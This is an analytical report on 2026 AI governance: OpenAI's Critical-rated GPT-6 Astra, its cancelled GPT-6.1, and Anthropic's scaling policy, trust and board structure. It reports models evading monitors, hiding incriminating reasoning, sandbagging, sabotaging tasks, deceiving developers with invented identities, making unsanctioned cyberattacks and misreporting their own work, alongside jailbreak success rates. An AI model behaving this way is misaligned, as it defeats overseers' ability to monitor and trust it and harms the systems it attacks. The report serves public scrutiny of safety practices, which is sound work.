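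### GPT-6 Astra: released at the Critical threshold

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had not taken part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the first precautions. The company isolated its tests more strictly, monitored every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard. On 1 September the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model, and it released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

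OpenAI based the rating partly on work by its own experts. Directed by them, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Irregular, an outside security firm, got more mixed results. Astra solved far more of Irregular's challenges than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One could therefore argue that Astra had not reached Critical. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, which obliged it to add safeguards.

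These are some of the main results from *Path to Astra* and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the detailed safety report that accompanied the launch:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 solved | 86 of 226 solved |
| Average success in Irregular's long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Requests refused in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
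| Tests in which the model attacked surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |

The last two rows measure how safely the models behaved. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, and 8.5% of them still worked on Astra. An attacker who made ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore adds further safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers. A filter that caught nine in ten of the requests that got past the model would reduce the 59% to about 8%, provided it did not tend to miss the same requests as the model. The company also refused more requests from accounts it considered risky and at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. Other monitors check whether Astra itself is doing something unauthorised, and can stop it.

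There was also evidence against release, and OpenAI published some of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform in tests and sometimes sabotage a task without being detected. OpenAI responded that Astra did these things mainly under instruction and that it broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. But the company was relying on the monitors as a backup in case its alignment training had failed, and they had become less dependable on a more dangerous model.

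Britain's AI Security Institute disagreed with OpenAI about how well Astra behaved. On 28 September it reported that in simulations Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model had invented identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk of the institute said Astra also attacked targets it had described as real.

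Both sets of results may be accurate. OpenAI based the test in the table's last row on the Hugging Face breach, and it had already used lessons from that breach to make Astra safer. A model may behave well in a familiar kind of situation and badly in a new one. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures did not show that Astra was reliable in other settings.

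A separate dispute concerned whether OpenAI had followed its own rule. The *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI did neither in time and improvised the safeguards once it had the model. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the breach and held back a large training run until 28 August. On 18 August it promised to update the framework. Whether OpenAI complied depends on whether writing the standard in August, when the model already existed, counts as specifying it. A standard written after the model exists is easier to fit to the safeguards a company already has.

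A breach of that rule might also carry no legal penalty. California can penalise an AI developer for failing to follow the safety framework it publishes under state law, but OpenAI published a separate document for that purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. The critics call it a watered-down version of the older *Preparedness Framework*. The new framework omits the promise to halt development and makes outside testing optional. OpenAI presents it as a legal baseline and says that it will keep using the *Preparedness Framework* where its own practices go further. That may be sincere, but the promise to halt development remains voluntary.

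According to the system card, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* mentions the board's committee. The committee may have approved the release, and on one reading of California's agreement it had to. But the public would most want to know what the committee asked and was told when the decision is whether to release the company's first Critical model.

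### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopped before launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of GPT-6 Astra, in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, and the company confirmed this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done.

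In April 2025 OpenAI had let favourable results outweigh a concern about behaviour. This time it did what it had promised after GPT-4o and withheld a model because of its behaviour, even though the model was better at some tasks. The concern was also easier to act on because it came from failed tests rather than an impression. The cancellation came at a bad time for OpenAI, because its annual developer conference was a day away and some users were threatening to switch to Anthropic.

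It is less clear whether OpenAI applied the same standard to the model already on sale. The British institute's findings about GPT-6 Astra, published on the day the cancellation became public, also described a model exceeding its authority. OpenAI could reply that its own tests showed GPT-6.1 was worse. But cancelling a product nobody has used is also much easier than withdrawing one that customers depend on, and a committee should check that this is not the reason for treating two models differently.

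No one inside OpenAI is known to have dissented publicly in this case. Jain gave the reasons for the cancellation, but neither Stanciuc's report nor the commentary in Transformer, an AI news site, identifies who made the decision or mentions the committee. If the committee forced the cancellation, it is the best evidence so far that the committee's veto works, but if management acted alone, it is evidence only of management's restraint.

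### Warnings from people who left

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned over safety concerns by early October. He said the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

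OpenAI could cite in its defence that it had cancelled a major release, GPT-6.1, only days before, but one cancelled release does not answer Robinson's complaint about culture. Culture has most influence on ordinary working decisions that never reach the Safety Advisory Group, such as the staff's decision to keep a test running on 27 June. Robinson's job makes his criticism worth investigating. A director could check it by asking him which statements in the safety reports he had found hard to get right, and who had resisted.

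Three other safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote directly to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group after OpenAI dismissed them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Tomek Korbak had been studying why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. All three deny having caused a leak to the press, but they are in a dispute with their former employer, so the committee should not simply take their word for what happened. It still has its own reason to find out whether staff are afraid. The *Preparedness Framework* allows any employee to report a suspected violation, but part-time directors will learn little this way if employees think they could lose their jobs for reporting.

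### Whether a company should decide at all

The day after the cancellation became public, Jackson (2026) praised the decision in the Transformer article *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, but called it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. He argued that companies have strong financial reasons to release their best models and that rivals may take advantage of anyone who waits. OpenAI had also repeatedly failed to contain its models and had taken weeks to tell Australian officials that an agent had gained access to government medical data. Jackson wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

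One argument for leaving the decision to the company is that its staff learn of problems first. OpenAI's staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 before the public had heard of them, and they could cancel the launch without proving anything to a court. A regulator bound by a written standard might have had to allow the release, since "didn't quite meet the bar" is not a legal test. The warning about GPT-4o was even vaguer, so a regulator would have had more trouble acting on it.

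But these are reasons to let a company refuse to release its own model, and Jackson does not propose removing that right. A reader replied to him that only a model's creator can decide not to release it. Even if that is true, someone else could hold a veto over releases the creator wants to make, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra. A government veto would probably not have affected GPT-4o, because few governments would inspect a change in a chatbot's personality, but it could have affected GPT-6 Astra, about which a government institute and the company reached different conclusions.

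The United States had already tried something close to a veto. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain, against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, which had launched Fable 5 for general use three days earlier, had to withdraw both models and restored them on 1 July. The only known technical basis is the one *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes, a general national-security concern about the models' cyber capabilities. The government then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed it. OpenAI agreed and released the model to the public on 9 July.

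An executive order that month also called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic may not feel free to refuse. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

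The June intervention supports part of Jackson's case. The government could act against a release that a company had already approved, and was willing to restrain two competitors within weeks of each other, so neither could simply profit from the other's delay. But outsiders cannot tell whether the order was justified, because officials have not disclosed what they would accept as safe. The 19-day ban might have been a prudent pause while Anthropic fixed something, or a mistake that the government corrected. OpenAI at least published a definition of Critical, its test results and some of the evidence against its own decision. A government that takes over the decision should have to publish as much, except for details that would help attackers.

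Even a well-run government veto on releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it came from models still being tested. To prevent it, someone independent would have had to be monitoring the tests in May or June. In November 2026 OpenAI began a trial of such an arrangement, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors could give Kolter's committee the technical staff it seems to lack, if they can report to it directly before management decides.

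## Anthropic: safety policy, trust and founders

OpenAI's board committee can delay a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated employee normally make the final decision about a model, and the directors hear about it afterwards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects most of the company's directors and can sometimes block a decision itself.

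### From a risk report to a decision

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and has revised it often. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to publishing, every three to six months, a risk report that assesses the danger of a catastrophe and explains whether the benefits justify that danger. Each report covers every publicly released model, and any model used inside the company that poses much greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic doesn't write a full report for each launch, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

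Anthropic's specialists draft the report, and their colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism then go to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. Afterwards they send the board and the trust their decision, the report and the internal criticism. Anthropic's directors therefore see the criticism themselves, whereas OpenAI's directors in 2023 relied on a secret memo.

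The policy requires both approvals, so in principle the officer can stop the chief executive. But the officer is also an employee, and the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two.

The board and the trust get a veto only when management's case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Both must then explicitly approve the report. Suppose three companies are building such models, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if all of them continue, 9% if one stops and zero if all three stop. Each company can correctly say that its own pause would lower the chance by only one percentage point. If all three act on that argument, the chance stays at 10%, so the argument deserves a second opinion.

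The policy is less clear about who decides that the exception applies. It applies when marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about what the policy means. The officer, one of the two people whose authority the exception limits, can therefore decide whether to invoke it. The trust would still receive the report and could protest, but only after the decision.

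At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. The board gets a summary of these complaints every quarter, and an employee with a complaint about the officer can take it to a director. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sensible.

### Who reviews the reports from outside

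Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review of its risk reports. But its policy requires outside review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and, in its public version, leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, a normal year of progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the pace, developers would make two years' progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

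In July Anthropic clarified that the pace of progress has to double in absolute terms to cross the threshold. If progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI, and AI brings it back to normal, that does not count. Anthropic's reasoning is that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace is no sign of that. However, someone worried about how much of the research people still understand and control would want an outside review even then.

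Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it finds this difficult. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). An amendment in April partly makes up for this weakness by letting the trust demand an outside review of any risk report, whatever management thinks of the model.

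Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trust must approve them. Reviewers need to know how safety tests can mislead, and they cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close relationship with anyone who works there. They should also not depend on Anthropic and similar companies for all of their income. Microsoft and OpenAI published nothing comparable about the panel that was to verify AGI.

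The reviewers' only power is to inform. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their criticism could arrive 37 days after the board received a decision management had already made. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review happen before the board's, and may require this later.

### Dropping the promise to pause alone

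Before February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. It would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its safety policy, published on 24 February, ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

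What Anthropic recommends for every company differs greatly from what it promises to do itself when the models are the most dangerous. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the company that has it make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal it or get past its safeguards. Anthropic promises that its own protections for such a model will be at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons, and that they will apply to more kinds of request.

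Anthropic's stated reason is a collective-action problem. If one careful company paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic accepts that this situation has not arisen yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay. If a model crosses the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The condition about competitors will be hard to meet, because in October 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were within five points of one another on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic will also delay to match its competitors'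 safety measures if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had presented the old promise as binding. The company's change log supports them. Its October 2024 entry refers to "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Someone who joined Anthropic, or argued against stricter laws, because of that commitment has good reason to feel misled. Anthropic responds that it always meant the policy to be a living document. But a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes expensive gives outsiders little protection in the situation they most worry about.

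The trust could not have vetoed the change under the present rules. The chief executive and the officer propose amendments, the board approves them, and the trust has a right to be consulted. The same procedure applies to changes in the trust's own powers over risk reports and reviewers, so a later board could remove those powers over the trustees' objections. The trustees could then replace the directors they had elected.

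Whether the February decision was right depends mostly on how competitors would respond to a pause, which is a causal question. If they would all carry on, a pause by Anthropic might achieve little. If some would pause too, or if governments would find it easier to act once a leading company had stopped, the old promise was valuable. There is little evidence either way. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, some users threatened to move to Anthropic, which shows that caution can drive customers away but not that it left the world less safe.

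### Who elects the board after the share offering

Anthropic (2026) priced its first public share offering at $83 a share on 18 November, and trading was due to begin the next day. The company has five classes of shares. The cover of the preliminary prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out their rights:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
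| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The board has seven seats. The general vote fills three, so the founders decide who gets them even if every other shareholder disagrees. The trust fills the other four, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trust could elect only one of five directors when Anthropic set it up in 2023, but its share was due to grow to a majority over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

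The employees' vote limits the trust's control of its fourth seat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that one of the trust's four directors is "designated". If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and put the decision to the employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Stock-exchange rules normally require the committee to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board.

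The trust can be sure of only three of the seven seats. To get a majority, it needs a fourth director, whom the committee or, failing that, the employees must accept. If the trust wanted to replace directors to stop a popular and profitable release, the committee could force a vote among shareholders. OpenAI's staff had no formal vote in 2023, but they defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in a similar dispute, which may let them settle it without resigning.

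In late October the trust did not have a majority in practice either. It had elected three of the six sitting directors. Jay Kreps had left the board in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the trust had yet to replace him. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any dispute in which the trust's three directors opposed the other three. The trustees could have changed that by filling the seat.

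The founders may disagree among themselves too. Four of the seven can direct the whole 50.1%, according to 凤凰网. If they can't form a majority, their votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders in proportion, so a split would leave the decision to the investors whose influence the structure is meant to limit. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has ended, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, KSL reports. An outsider would then need more than one election to take over the board.

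It is less clear who can override the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the October prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Either way, the trust is better protected from outside shareholders than from the people who run and staff the company.

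Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic and have no general vote, but Anthropic can also come under pressure because it depends on its suppliers for computing power. Zinner puts its commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. The suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner stresses that this doesn't show that any supplier has used these rights to press for anything. Still, these bills would make a long pause expensive for Anthropic, whoever elects its directors. In an Associated Press story republished by ABC News as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the "real test" would come when the public benefit became costly.

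### The trustees' expertise and powers

Mowshowitz also argues that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The people on it are one way to test this. 凤凰网 listed the following trustees and directors in late October, when each body had a vacancy:

| Person | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Trustee, chair | Global health; formerly managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell |
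| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Economist; former chair of the US Federal Reserve |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | National security; heads the Center for a New American Security |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Physicist at Harvard |
| Dario Amodei | Director | Chief executive and AI researcher |
| Daniela Amodei | Director, chair | President of Anthropic |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director | Partner at the investment firm Spark Capital |
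| Reed Hastings | Director elected by the trust | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Director elected by the trust | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; former White House official |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director elected by the trust | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis |

Mowshowitz is right about expertise. The prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four trustees cover the last three fields well, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a lawyer and expert on international affairs, joined the trust earlier and was no longer listed as a trustee in October. The trust has not put a safety specialist on the board either. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL, whereas OpenAI's equivalent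 includes Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who both work on machine learning.

Anthropic's trust can order an outside review, reject a reviewer it considers too friendly, and refuse to approve a risk report that relies on competitors' bad behaviour. It gained the powers over reviewers only in April 2026. But it ordinarily cannot stop a model's release. Anthropic calls the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", which is accurate only if its power to replace directors counts as a check. Replacing directors takes time, and a released model can't be recalled from everyone who has already used it.

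Trustees without technical training can still use these powers well. Like Goldman's novice, they can sensibly choose a disinterested reviewer. A former central banker knows how institutions rationalize taking risks, and Narasimhan's industry has to test its products before selling them. But the trustees will struggle to notice when a reassuring report addresses the wrong question. One safety researcher among five trustees could notice this, and the trust has a vacancy.

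The trust's independence also depends on its members. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. The founders helped choose the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said this could preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He also said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board over a dangerous release. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* fills that gap by naming the chief executive and the officer, but it is voluntary and the board can change it.

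### Claude Mythos Preview: a release to selected organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, a leap in hacking ability. It chose to give the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. It could instead have released the model to everyone with its existing safeguards, or kept it inside the company until it had better ones.

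No threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains this choice. The July version still covers only chemical and biological weapons, AI that might sabotage its users, and automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the change log does not mention removing one. Anthropic was therefore using its general freedom to be more careful than its policy required. The policy gives such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and it is unclear how much the board or the trust took part. Anthropic deserves credit for holding Mythos back voluntarily, but no rule would have prevented a general release.

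Anthropic was also the main source for the claim that Mythos was so capable, and a company gains prestige when people believe it has a model too powerful to sell. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice.

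Attackers need to turn a flaw into a working attack, and Epoch AI confirmed the jump in that ability. Defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws. The review therefore supports Anthropic's reason for keeping Mythos from the public better than it supports the promised benefit of sharing it with defenders.

Defenders also had less time than the seven months might suggest. On 9 June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic relied on safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, an American export-control order forced it to withdraw Fable 5, so the government evidently judged the danger differently.

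Finding flaws does little good until someone fixes them. In November, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total were fixed. The ledger runs well past June, and some fixes may be missing from it. But if the figure is roughly right, the speed of repair limited what the programme could achieve. Before choosing a staged release, a board should ask how many fixes the early users can make before the general release, and whether the company will wait for those fixes.

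### Disagreement inside the company

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The newsletter also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. That month AI company leaders called for slower development. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) describes Dario Amodei as one of the first AI executives to do so.

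| Source | View of the danger | What follows for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI could cause human extinction | It is not acting responsibly, so he left |
| Hubinger | Above 10% within a decade, but low from current models | He was still leading its alignment science when he gave the estimate |
| Amodei | Serious enough to slow down | Companies should slow down, and government should block unsafe models |
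| The prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it | Mentions extinction only briefly | It will not slow down alone |

Coxon and Hubinger may not disagree much about the danger. A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, which hardly anyone would accept from another industry. Hubinger's estimate is also much higher than that of the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who gave a 10% chance of a less complete catastrophe by 2100, assuming rapid progress. If the two men differ mainly about whether a worried researcher does more good inside the company, better estimates of the risk will not settle their disagreement.

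Hubinger's two judgements are consistent, because he expects later models to be more dangerous. But they show a limit of the risk reports, which mainly assess models that already exist. Anthropic could correctly find each model low-risk, or only a little riskier than the last, and use it to build the next one. Coxon objects to where that process leads. The board could ask the report's drafters also to estimate the risk from the models Anthropic expects to have in two years, and ask Hubinger and some of the company's critics to explain how their own estimates differ.

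Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also finds that Anthropic will not undertake "Pacing the Frontier", a programme for slowing development, on its own. It will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but thinks the other measures are useless unless the whole industry adopts them. Companies can be sued over misleading statements in a prospectus, so this is better evidence of what Anthropic will do than an interview. Amodei can sincerely want the industry to slow down while Anthropic keeps pace with its rivals. But investors and officials should understand his call for a slowdown as a request for rules that bind everyone, not as a forecast that Anthropic will slow down.

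On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and also cited the promise it had dropped in February. *The Next Web* reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

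The number of signatures is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic is, because people who agreed on the sentence they signed could still disagree about every forecast behind it. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. A safety researcher might sign because he expects a catastrophe, and an accelerationist because he thinks the company's warnings are hypocritical.

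The statement's facts are easier to check than its verdict. Anthropic did drop the promise, and if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, it does plan to automate AI research. Whether that makes Anthropic unsafe depends on the comparison. Anthropic's policy implies that the world would be in more danger if the most careful developers fell behind. The signers could reply that another fast competitor makes every developer hurry.

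The trust can order an outside review of that argument. Every risk report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks, and the trust can have that section reviewed on its own. It could ask the reviewers what Anthropic's presence at the frontier has changed, such as which safeguards competitors copied and which releases they brought forward to keep up.

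## Expert panels for governments

Few civil servants can check a claim about a frontier model themselves, so governments turn to panels of outside experts. California Governor Gavin Newsom appointed a working group after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. About 30 countries nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence on AI's abilities and dangers. In November 2026 the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new group of cryptographers, took two weeks to assess mathematical results that Anthropic had found with AI.

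| | California working group | International AI Safety Report | CIRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | The governor named three leaders | Britain chose the chair; countries and international bodies nominated advisers | Undisclosed in its statement; Anthropic sent the results to several members |
| Question | How should the state govern frontier models? | What does the evidence show? | Do the results threaten encryption standards? |
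| Record of dissent | No minority report | Describes rival views without counting who holds them | None |
| What officials did next | Passed a narrower law | Many backed it; the United States declined to back the 2026 edition | Reaffirmed the standards |

### The dispute over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The state could have sued a developer whose violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

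Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, supported the bill. They argued that the next generation of models might help people build biological weapons or attack infrastructure. The leading companies had already promised to test for such dangers, and the bill would have made that testing mandatory while letting developers choose the tests. Its cost threshold exempted almost all start-ups and universities.

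Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, replied in *Fortune* that the bill would harm people it did not cover. If developers were held responsible for what others did with their models, they might stop releasing them openly, and academics depend on open models. Wiener had already amended the bill to limit the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and to make anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. These changes answered part of Li's objection, but a developer could still fear a lawsuit over cheaper modifications.

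Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. He argued that an electric motor can drive a blender or a guided bomb, and that nobody asks the motor's maker to rule out its use in a bomb. LeCun thought that the fear of catastrophe was unfounded and that rules on research would do great damage.

Newsom therefore had to settle several disputes with one decision. LeCun and Bengio disagreed about how dangerous future models would be. Li's objection was about how the bill would affect open research, and she could have made it even if she shared Bengio's fears. Ng's was largely about who should be responsible, a question that no test of a model could answer.

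Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He said smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

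This was closest to Ng's argument and did not depend on LeCun's view of the danger. It is also an odd reason for having no law at all, because if small models are dangerous too, the legislature could have extended the law to cover them. The call for better evidence was a stronger reason, provided somebody then gathered that evidence.

### A working group led by an opponent of the bill

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes would help the state develop "workable guardrails". Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and later became an Anthropic trustee. Chayes was the dean of computing at Berkeley. The group began its work after the veto, so it could not have influenced that decision.

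Li had publicly opposed the bill, and the investors in World Labs, a start-up she had founded, included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against it. Newsom could have guessed her views on regulation, much as the Science Research Council could have guessed Lighthill's on basic research. But Li shared the leadership with two others, and a larger group of academics wrote the report. The group also published a draft for comment in March 2025 before finishing in June.

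*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* expressed more concern than Li's article. The group warned that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm. It found that the evidence of risks from biological weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft. It also argued that the state can act before a harm occurs, just as people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode.

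The group declined to support or oppose any particular bill. It recommended measures that would produce information, and Wiener used many of them in a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| What the working group favoured | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
| Public information about safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
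| Protection for whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle catastrophic risks, and an anonymous channel inside large companies |
| Reports of harmful incidents | Developers must tell the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside evaluation, with legal protection for independent researchers | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators; no compulsory audits and no such protection |
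| Thresholds that officials can update | A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue; a state department recommends changes each year |

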